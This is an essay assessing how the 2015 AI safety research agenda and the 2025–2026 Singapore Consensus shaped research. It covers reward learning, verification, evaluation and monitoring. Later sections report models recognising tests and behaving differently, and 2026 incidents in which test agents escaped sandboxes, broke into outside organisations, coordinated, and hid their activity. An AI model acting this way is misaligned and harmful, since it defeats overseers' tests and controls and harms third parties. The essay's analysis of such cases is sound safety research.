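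If she makes one of each instead, she gets 1 and loses 0.04. But a robot that expects her to teach can conclude that she has no strong preference and make 50 of each, worth 50, a gain of 3.2.

This explains why a robot should expect people to exaggerate, demonstrate and explain. It also assumes that the person and the robot understand each other's strategy, a demanding assumption for a customer with a new machine. The calculations are also difficult, but *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) found a way to do them with exponentially less computation and allowed for people who don't act perfectly rationally. Owain Evans of Oxford, who won $227,212, worked on the related problem of inferring preferences from people who are ignorant or inconsistent.

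The method that companies adopted was a different one. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes it beside the cooperative game. People compare two short examples of a system's behaviour and choose the better one. A program adjusts an estimated reward $r$ to fit their choices, and the system trains on the estimate. The usual assumption is that

$$\Pr(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}},$$

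so if $A$ scores one point more than $B$, people should choose $A$ about 73 per cent of the time. Paul Christiano and five others at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method for modern neural networks in 2017. OpenAI later used it to make language models follow instructions, and it became a standard part of training chatbots.

Training on human feedback solves a simpler problem than the one in the article. The system learns which answers people approve of when asked, and people can approve of flattery. The cooperative game followed from the article, but training on human feedback, the approach to human values that most people have encountered in practice, spread for commercial reasons, because it made products much more useful.

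### Problems that advanced for other reasons

The article's programme for formal verification started from systems that engineers design. The grants supported the same approach. André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University received $200,000 and made major contributions to KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of machines such as cars and aircraft. Verification of neural networks advanced separately. In 2017 Guy Katz and four colleagues at Stanford published Reluplex, a method they tested on networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Reluplex can prove that a network gives the right advice throughout a stated range of positions and speeds.

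The difficulty is in the number of cases. Each of the 300 units in one of these networks is either active or inactive, which allows up to

$$2^{300} \approx 2 \times 10^{90}$$

combinations. Reluplex avoids checking most of them, and later methods handle much larger networks. Large language models remain far out of reach, as the 2026 Singapore edition acknowledges. The main motive for this research was probably practical. Engineers wanted to use neural networks in aircraft and cars, and researchers had just discovered how easily small changes to an image could fool them.

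Labour-market forecasting was already an active subject in 2015. The article cites a 2013 estimate by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of which occupations computers might take over, and Osborne commented on a draft of the article. Erik Brynjolfsson, who also commented, wrote an open letter on the digital economy in 2015, which the Future of Life Institute says was inspired by its own letter. Economists can now measure the effects of real AI systems as well as forecast them. In 2025, Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues used payroll records to show that employment of young workers had fallen, relative to other workers, in the jobs most exposed to AI. He had been writing about automation long before the Puerto Rico meeting, and the arrival of chatbots in late 2022 explains the recent surge of research much better than the meeting does.

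The institute achieved more on autonomous weapons through campaigning than through research grants. Heather Roff of the University of Denver received $136,918 to study meaningful human control over weapons, and in 2016 she co-wrote a briefing paper on the concept for talks at the United Nations. A separate open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons had over 22,000 signatures by the end of 2015, including more than 3,000 from AI and robotics researchers.

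Human Rights Watch called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2012, and governments began discussing them at the UN in 2014, but more than ten years later they still had no treaty. On 28 September 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that ministers and UN officials had called for negotiations to begin in November. The 2015 article's research questions, such as how to define autonomy precisely enough for a ban, remain relevant, but disagreement between governments has contributed at least as much to the delay as the lack of answers to them.

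Containment received no award in 2015, but in 2016 James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy published *The AGI Containment Problem*, on how to test a dangerous system safely. Kramár had helped to draft the 2015 article, and both he and Babcock were volunteers at the institute. The subject then became important because companies began to sell agents and needed sandboxes for them. Sandboxes are still unreliable. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had reached outside systems from tests that should have isolated them.

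### Resource acquisition

The article raises the question of when a system would do best by acquiring resources, and suggests experiments with simple systems. Of the eight problems, this one has had the least direct follow-up. Some early theoretical work came from people close to the article, including a 2016 toy model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which a system whose goals concern only part of its world still has reason to strip the rest of resources.

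One paper on the institute's list bears on the article's suggestion of "domestic" goals with limited scope. Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed a "quantilizer" (2016), a system that doesn't look for the best possible plan. It starts from a range of ordinary plans, such as those people would normally choose, and picks at random from the best fraction $q$ of them. Each plan then becomes at most $1/q$ times as likely as before, so for any kind of harm

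$$\text{expected harm} \leq \frac{\text{expected harm of an ordinary plan}}{q}.$$

If one ordinary plan in a million involves seizing resources, a system that picks from the top 1 per cent will choose such a plan at most one time in 10,000. The guarantee weakens as this fraction, $q$, gets smaller, which is also when the system becomes most useful. It also depends on a trustworthy range of ordinary plans.

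Later research has often approached the subject through shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) examines whether a system that allows shutdown in one setting will also do so in a similar one. Its definition counts a system as safe if it eventually shuts down, even if it resists for a while. The definition does not directly address how much a system will acquire while it is running.

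Developers now test whether their models can acquire resources. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources, and found it ineffective at this. Such tests measure ability, but the article's question was when a system would have reason to use that ability. It's not surprising that researchers neglected this question, since nobody needs an answer to ship a product and the theory is hard to apply to systems whose goals nobody can state.

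### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016, six researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an agenda that did not come out of a conference. They were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané, then at Google; John Schulman of OpenAI; Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford; and Christiano, then at Berkeley. The paper covers accidents in machine learning and leaves out economics, law and weapons. It illustrates its five problems with a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to (side effects), or cover its cameras so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). Its owner has too little time to check everything it does (scalable oversight). It might experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration), or carry habits from an office into a factory where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

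Reward hacking and distributional shift were both in the 2015 article. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) differs mainly in being more usable as a research agenda. It suggests experiments for each problem that a graduate student could run with existing tools, while the 2015 article mostly describes a problem and cites some literature.

Citation totals would be a poor way to compare the influence of the 2015 article and *Concrete Problems*. Machine learning is a huge field whose researchers constantly cite one another's preprints, and references to the 2015 article are easily confused with references to the open letter. Matching topics doesn't separate their influence either, since four of the eight environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds* match problems in *Concrete Problems* and five match problems in the 2015 article.

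*Concrete Problems* was not independent of the 2015 article, which it cites among earlier calls for work on safety. At least half of its co-authors had taken part in the programme that grew out of Puerto Rico. Christiano and Steinhardt had both won awards in the institute's competition, and Amodei was on its review panel as Open Philanthropy's adviser. He argued for 11 proposals, of which ten reached the second round and four won money. *Concrete Problems* is therefore better evidence of what practical researchers thought was missing from the 2015 article than of what would have happened without that article.

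Reward hacking and scalable oversight, two of the problems listed in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), are now standard subjects at AI companies and appear in the Singapore Consensus. This is weak evidence that the list guided research, because the paper covered problems close to its writers' own work, and their employers were about to invest heavily in that work.

### Did deep learning set the direction?

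A rival explanation is that deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) and company spending determined which problems advanced. This fits the pattern well. Human feedback and sandboxing made products work, and both advanced quickly. Logical uncertainty and the theory of resource acquisition had no commercial use and faded or never got going.

The programme anticipated little of this when it made its 2015 awards. Only two of the project summaries name deep learning, and those projects together received $141,642, about 2 per cent of the total. Open Philanthropy noticed the gap at the time. Part of the reason may be that finalists had heard that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to win, and that some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Many of the funded projects lasted three years on an average of about $60,000 a year,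 which Open Philanthropy's staff thought was less than the cost of one graduate student. Technology companies were already spending heavily on AI, as Fortune (2015) noted in its report on the awards.

Supporters of the article can reply that its main effect was to make a marginal subject respectable and draw researchers in. There is some evidence for this. Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, won $200,000 to study how systems can act safely when they meet something their designers never thought of. In February 2016 he devoted his presidential address to making AI robust. That June, Steinhardt, Dietterich and others ran a workshop on reliable machine learning at one of the field's main conferences, and a report on the workshop described a research community "coalescing nicely" around the subject.

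According to Open Philanthropy, an official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell then argued for including similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. Open Philanthropy thought that a US defence research programme on explaining AI decisions might also have resulted partly from the publicity, but had no specific evidence for this.

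Training on human feedback looks like the strongest case for the commercial explanation, but it also has links to the 2015 programme. Of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper, Christiano had won an award, Amodei had reviewed proposals, Shane Legg had attended the Puerto Rico conference, and Jan Leike had co-written a paper on the institute's list of results. Companies paid for the research, but several of the people who did it already belonged to a small community concerned with safety.

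That still doesn't prove that the article drew them in. Christiano had co-written a 2014 paper that the article cites, and Legg had worried publicly about the dangers of advanced AI for years. Dietterich is a better example because he was an established researcher in mainstream machine learning, though he too had commented on the draft. The article and its grants probably did more to connect and encourage people who were already interested than to recruit people who weren't.

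Two subjects missing from the article grew at least as fast as most of the problems it listed, which provides a rough check on its influence. Research on discrimination by AI systems grew rapidly after 2016, when journalists at ProPublica reported racial bias in software that American courts used to predict reoffending, and it soon had its own conference. Interpretability became a major research area at AI companies, though one of the 2015 awards, for robots that explain themselves, was related to it.

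## What has happened to the Singapore priorities since 2025

The Singapore Consensus is only about a year and a half old, so there is much less evidence of its effects than of the 2015 article's. Its own drafters give the fullest account of what has changed. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues open most topics with notes on recent developments and remaining challenges. The table summarises their notes on six priorities.

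| Priority | Development since 2025 | Remaining challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | New benchmarks appear regularly, but some models now recognise tests | Results are a poor guide to real-world behaviour and worst cases |
| Access for outside evaluators | Academics agree that deeper access allows closer scrutiny | Trade-offs with security and efficiency; existing arrangements fall short of what is possible |
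| Open-weight models | They have become much more capable and popular | Users can switch off filters and retrain the model |
| Interpretability | Some developers use it to supplement their safety tests | Its advantage over simpler methods is unclear |
| Quantitative and formal verification | Research continues on systems that are "safe by design" | Methods are not practical for the most advanced systems |
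| Incident reporting and response | Case studies have improved understanding of how to respond | Future incidents are hard to prepare for; organisations don't use known methods |

Bengio and colleagues describe these developments without crediting any of them to the 2025 edition. Many contributors work in the fields being assessed, and most of the notes have no figures a reader could check. The notes are still useful because the contributors often admit that a problem has got harder, or that a popular method hasn't proved its worth.

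### Tests that models recognise

Testing became more common between the two editions, but some results became harder to trust. Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the model's output often included suspicions that it was being tested. According to Bengio and colleagues, Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends.

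A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a system misbehaves in a fraction $b$ of ordinary conversations, recognises a test with probability $r$, and always behaves well when it does. Testers will then see

$$\text{observed rate} = (1-r)\,b.$$

If the system misbehaves 1 per cent of the time, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.1 per cent of conversations. A clean record is also weaker evidence. Without test recognition, 10,000 random conversations with no failures would put the true failure rate below about 3 in 10,000. If the system recognised nine tests in ten, only about 1,000 of those conversations would be informative, and the true rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000.

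Testers don't know $r$. Apollo saw the problem because the model wrote down its suspicions, but another model might recognise tests without saying so. Bengio and colleagues suggest removing the cues that give tests away, designing tests that are harder to game, and watching for suspicious behaviour during testing. They say it is unclear how reliably future systems will recognise well-designed tests. Researchers haven't solved this problem, so it is a good example of an obstacle that more research could remove.

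Bengio and colleagues also want evaluation reports to state the version of the system, the environment, the task and the criteria for success. An agent with tools and memory can do things the same model can't do in a chat window, so a score without these details is little evidence of what a product built on that model can do.

Some recent testing addresses gaps that the agenda identifies, such as the shortage of safety benchmarks in many languages. The web page for the new edition, Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), also presents a red-teaming challenge in which people from 14 countries tried to make AI applications leak data. Working in English and regional languages, they found inconsistent security and inadequate protection across languages. Singapore's AI Safety Institute also worked with its Korean counterpart to test whether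 agents could do routine office work without leaking data. The agenda probably had little influence on the red-teaming challenge, since *Strengthening global AI Safety*, written by IMDA officials, describes an earlier regional challenge of the same kind.

### Access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can find out what a model is able to do by examining a version without trained refusals, whereas those who can only send messages to a chatbot may see nothing but refusals. Bengio and colleagues write that secure ways to give evaluators this deeper access are known to be possible. The open questions are which tests need which level of access, how to build the infrastructure efficiently, and how to ensure that audit results affect a company's decisions.

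Most AI companies could already give outside evaluators more access than they do. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that AI companies give independent evaluators access like an employee's to check safety practices and report misbehaviour by AI systems, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. This requires no scientific breakthrough, but it depends on trusting the evaluator with the company's secrets. The "double-blind" arrangement that Song and colleagues proposed in 2025 would require less trust, but it still needs engineering work.

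### Safeguards for open-weight models

The most encouraging result that Bengio and colleagues report on open-weight models is a 2025 finding by O'Brien and others. Removing text about biological hazards from a model's training data made the model more than ten times as resistant to learning that material later as safeguards added after training did.

The other main approach is "unlearning", which suppresses a dangerous ability in a finished model. In outside tests, the best tamper-resistant methods withstand only several hundred steps of further training. That is better than ordinary safeguards, which a few dozen steps can often undo, but an attacker can keep training. Filtering probably works better because an attacker has to teach the model something it never knew, whereas unlearning may leave traces that further training can recover.

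Nobody knows which abilities filtering can prevent. Text about dangerous pathogens is fairly easy to identify, but it would be much harder to remove what a model needs to attack software without also removing what it needs to write software. Filtering experiments are also slow and expensive because each one requires training a new model.

Adoption is a problem here too. Before releasing a model's parameters, a developer can try retraining it for harm, as an attacker would, to see how bad the worst case is. Bengio and colleagues say few developers do this. Some are about to release open-weight models whose biological abilities match those of closed models that already need special safeguards. Bengio and colleagues also warn that a major biological attack with AI's help may be possible "within months or years". This range is too wide for a government to judge how fast to act, but even its far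 end is soon compared with the length of a research programme.

### Interpretability and verification

Some developers have begun using interpretability outside research, to supplement alignment tests and to monitor models as they run.

These techniques may be worth using even if they don't beat simpler ones, such as studying a model's outputs. Suppose a simple monitor catches 80 of every 100 deceptive answers, and a monitor that examines the model's internal workings catches only 70. The second monitor adds nothing if those 70 are all among the 80, but if they include 15 of the 20 that the simple monitor missed, the two together catch 95. Researchers therefore need to compare which failures each method catches, as well as how many.

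The 2026 edition adds a way to understand models that borrows from psychology. Researchers run experiments on a model's behaviour, as they might on a person's, to learn whether its "persona" is a coherent pattern that will carry over to new situations. Bengio and colleagues doubt that this will ever provide very strong assurance.

Mathematical verification has made the least practical progress of the six priorities. One of its more likely uses is checking the barriers around a model, and the breaches of 2026 show why those barriers matter.

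### When the obstacle is adoption

Bengio and colleagues claim in three places that existing methods could have prevented recent incidents. They write "many" incidents in the executive summary but "some" in the body and conclusion. They don't go through the incidents one by one, so the weaker claim is better supported. They also write that scientific progress may not be the main bottleneck in managing AI's risks.

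Their notes contain several examples. The biggest barrier to labelling AI-generated images is getting companies to agree on standards and build them into products. Few AI companies are audited on how they handle safety problems. Some popular AI agents ignore "robots.txt" files, which websites have long used to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid.

For these problems, a better method might achieve less than wider use of an existing one. Suppose a safeguard stops 60 per cent of attempted misuse at the companies that have it, and half of all attempts take place there. The share it stops overall is

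$$0.6 \times 0.5 = 30\%.$$

Research that makes the safeguard 80 per cent effective raises the share of attempts it stops to 40 per cent. Getting more companies to adopt the existing version, so that it covers 90 per cent of attempts, raises that share to 54 per cent.

The calculation assumes that people don't choose a company for its weak safeguards, but some will. If everyone did, a safeguard at half the companies would stop nothing, and adoption would have to be almost universal. Even then, people could get around the safeguards by using open-weight models. This is a reason for governments to set common rules, and for researchers to work on resilience in case the rules fail.

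### Who has paid for the research

There is no public evidence that any of the programmes below chose its topics because of the Singapore Consensus, and some began before it existed.

The closest match in Singapore is a grant call from AI Singapore, the national AI programme. *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025* (2025) offers up to S$1.2 million per project under four themes. One is "Control of Agents", with alignment, safety and evaluation among its sub-themes. But AI Singapore announced the call on 15 April 2025, 11 days before the Exchange. The call is also broader than the Consensus. Two of its other themes are discrimination and copyright, which the Consensus has no sections on, and up to S$300,000 of each grant is for experts in the social sciences, humanities and arts.

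Before the Exchange met, Britain's AI Security Institute had announced grants of up to £200,000 each for work on society's resilience to AI (*20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*). The announcement came more than a year before the Singapore drafters made resilience a separate area.

A later and larger British programme, the Alignment Project, awarded £27 million to its first 60 research teams, chosen from more than 800 applications, according to Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*. The awards averaged £450,000. One went to LawZero for its "Scientist AI", the non-agentic guardrail that both editions of the Consensus recommend. But the British institute's research areas were among the Consensus's sources, so the funder may have influenced the agenda rather than the reverse. The projects also include work in economics and cognitive science,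 again a broader mix than the agenda's.

Companies pay for some outside research through the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, who share more than $5 million. One of them, Apollo Research, is building monitors to detect agents that scheme against their overseers. The grant topics (biosecurity, cybersecurity, agent evaluation and synthetic content) all match the Consensus, but the fund issued its calls for proposals late in the year before the awards, probably in 2024 and so before the Consensus was published.

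Two other Singaporean programmes came later, but they are weak evidence for different reasons. One is the national plan for 2025 to 2030 described in the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026). It funds fundamental AI, applied AI and training, according to *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore AI Research Week*. Responsible AI is one of its priority areas, according to The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026). The plan is so broad that it could fund nearly all of the Singapore priorities or very few of them.

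The other programme is much smaller. In November 2026 Singapore's Cyber Security Agency awarded about S$5.6 million to 13 projects, according to The Straits Times' *CSA awards $5.6m to 13 projects developing cybersecurity tools* (2026). One recipient, CloudsineAI, is developing software that maps everything an AI agent can reach, so that a company can reduce its access. This is close to the Consensus's principle of least privilege, but that principle is an old rule in computer security, and the newspaper attributes the need for such tools to that summer's AI breaches.

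### The breaches of July to September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not intended the attack, which the agents carried out to complete a task they had been given. About 700 agents took part. They spent more than two days inside the platform's systems, left notes for one another and tried to hide their activity.

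The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had breached three companies during testing, after a configuration error gave it internet access. Meta and Google also reported that their systems had hacked other organisations. In September an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government system. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* calls it a national healthcare database. The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026) calls it a Medicare statistics portal, which sounds less alarming because it may not contain individual medical records.

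These events allow a rough check on the 2026 edition, which the drafters discussed in May and published in July. Its main report doesn't mention the breaches, but it covers most of what went wrong.

| What happened | Related topic in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|
| Agents escaped a test environment | Sandboxing; verification of containment measures |
| Agents broke into another organisation to complete a task | Goals that a system pursues by unintended means |
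| Hundreds of agents cooperated | Interaction between agents |
| Agents tried to cover their tracks | Monitoring of systems that undermine control |
| An error gave a model internet access | Safety processes inside companies |
| Harm occurred before any public release | Outside awareness of companies' internal use of AI |

A list this broad would match almost any AI accident, so the overlap is not impressive in itself. The critical priorities are a better test because there are only three. One is to develop tests and controls that still work when AI systems try to evade them, and the breaches are a good reason to pursue it. Bengio and colleagues also warned that companies use their most capable models internally first, without outside oversight.

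In these cases the testing itself was the source of danger, but the agenda treats testing almost entirely as a way to measure danger. Its section on secure evaluation infrastructure covers protecting a developer's secrets and keeping the developer from knowing which tests an evaluator runs, but not protecting outsiders from the system under test. The 2025 edition's entry on containment, which Bengio and colleagues had just removed, was closer to this problem.

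The companion report on agents is a better guide, since it includes Anthropic's argument that isolating an agent also means limiting its network access. Claude then reached three companies because someone had left it connected to a network. The researchers knew about this safeguard, but Anthropic failed to apply it correctly after publicly arguing for it.

Mathematical proof alone would not have helped Anthropic. Suppose someone had proved that Claude could not affect outside systems as long as the test machine had no internet connection. The proof would not have applied, because the machine was connected. An automatic check of the connection before each test would have been more useful. The OpenAI case may be different, because OpenAI's agents broke out of a restricted environment. This suggests a weakness in the barrier itself, which better containment research could help fix.

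### What the 2026 edition says about loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". Following the International AI Safety Report, they write that evidence of the relevant abilities is growing but that current capabilities "remain insufficient to allow a loss of control".

The breaches don't refute this. People regained control, and according to CNA, OpenAI said in October that it had resumed training its most advanced models after tightening security and barring internet access. The news reports also don't describe agents that copied themselves to survive or earned money to keep running, which a lasting escape would probably require.

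But the breaches weaken the reassurance. Bengio and colleagues relied mostly on controlled experiments that tested one ability at a time, such as self-copying or resisting shutdown. At Hugging Face, agents combined escape, hacking, cooperation and concealment against a real organisation. Assessing abilities separately can miss what they make possible together.

Bengio and colleagues were also more worried than the sentence on current capabilities suggests. In the same section, they write of "credible fears" that some AI systems may soon behave like an invasive species in cyberspace. They cite existing agents that earn cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs, and point out that people could deliberately cause a loss of control by releasing such agents.

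### The leaders' declaration

On 21 September 2026, during the United Nations General Assembly, leaders of 20 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of the most advanced AI models. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, started the initiative, and Singapore signed the call. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, the leaders want companies to test models before deployment and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to consider an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring countries together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

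The declaration covers much the same topics as the few entries that Song and colleagues marked as areas of mutual interest in 2025, which included risk thresholds, tests of dangerous capabilities and shared incident records. The leaders wanted something that many countries could accept, much as the scientists had been looking for research that rivals could share.

This is probably not because the leaders used the Consensus. The reports on the declaration in The Straits Times, CNA and The Independent Singapore (*Singapore to sign joint statement on AI safety with 21 other nations*) don't mention it, and Singaporean outlets would have had good reason to point out a local connection. The breaches and the public warnings from AI executives that month are a simpler explanation, and governments had also been discussing testing and incident reporting for years.

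The United States and China did not sign, although the day before, their officials had pledged further talks with each other on AI safety. Their absence matters because the idea of mutual interest is supposed to appeal most to rivals. Broad agreement is easier to get from countries without leading AI companies to restrain.

### The incident-reporting pilot

On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, named the Singapore Consensus as one of the existing efforts that countries should build on, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. He was proposing a small, voluntary pilot for reporting AI incidents at an online meeting of leaders from 22 countries and the European Commission. Participants would first agree on common categories of incident and on what information to share, and then work out how to exchange it securely.

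Wong did not say that the pilot came from the Consensus, although Singapore had a reason to promote a document it had paid for and hosted. Both editions recommend shared incident reporting and, like Wong, compare it with aviation, but that is the obvious comparison. Recent events were probably the stronger influence. Two weeks earlier, at a closed-door meeting during a cybersecurity conference in Singapore, countries had pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to report AI-driven attacks faster (Ng, 2026, *Singapore International Cyber Week*).

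The Singapore Consensus compares incident reporting to aircraft makers pooling their accident data. Wong's proposal usefully adds reports of near misses, in which nobody was harmed, from governments and businesses that use AI as well as from its developers.

Near misses matter because serious accidents are too rare to reveal a trend quickly. If accidents happen independently, a yearly count of $n$ varies by about $\sqrt{n}$ through chance alone:

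$$\frac{\sqrt{4}}{4} = 50\%, \qquad \frac{\sqrt{400}}{400} = 5\%.$$

A rise from four accidents a year to six could easily be luck, while a rise from 400 near misses a year to 600 almost certainly has a cause, though the cause could be that more people have started reporting. Near misses also have to resemble the accidents people want to prevent. Many reports of chatbots giving wrong dates would not help predict a break-in.

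The pilot was still a proposal in late October. Finland and Norway said talks between experts would follow but set no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

Singapore's officials have begun to choose among the Consensus's topics. In September, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, named evaluation, safeguards and incident reporting as areas where countries could agree even if they regulate AI differently. At the same event, the country's chief AI officer, He Ruimin, said that bad people using capable models were probably a worse risk today than models escaping control. Zhang Hongjiang of Tsinghua University emphasised models' ability to deceive and evolve. He Ruimin and Zhang disagreed about which risks to put first, and neither edition of the Consensus attempts such a ranking. In the 2026 edition, Bengio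 and colleagues call misuse and evasive AI systems equally critical.

### Why it is too early to measure uptake

Research grants take a long time to produce results. AI Singapore announced its call in April 2025, chose the winners in November, and set 1 January 2026 as the start date for projects of up to three years. If another funder had issued a call in May 2025, as soon as it read the Consensus, and followed the same schedule, the research would have started in early 2026 and could run until 2029. Most safety papers published so far probably come from projects that began before the Consensus, so their number is a poor measure of its influence, and a lack of papers or grants that cite it isn't evidence that it failed.

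The three critical priorities are even newer, and their influence will be hard to separate from that of the breaches. If research on evasive AI systems grows quickly in 2027, the Consensus may deserve some credit, but companies whose agents had just broken into other organisations would have had strong reason to fund it anyway.

The breaches also complicate the comparison between the topics the drafters kept in 2026 and those they removed. Containment lost its entry in the control section just as agents were escaping from their test environments. If containment research now grows as fast as research on the critical priorities, this would suggest that accidents influence researchers more than agendas do. Corrigibility and deliberately flawed test models are better topics for the comparison because they are less directly related to the breaches.
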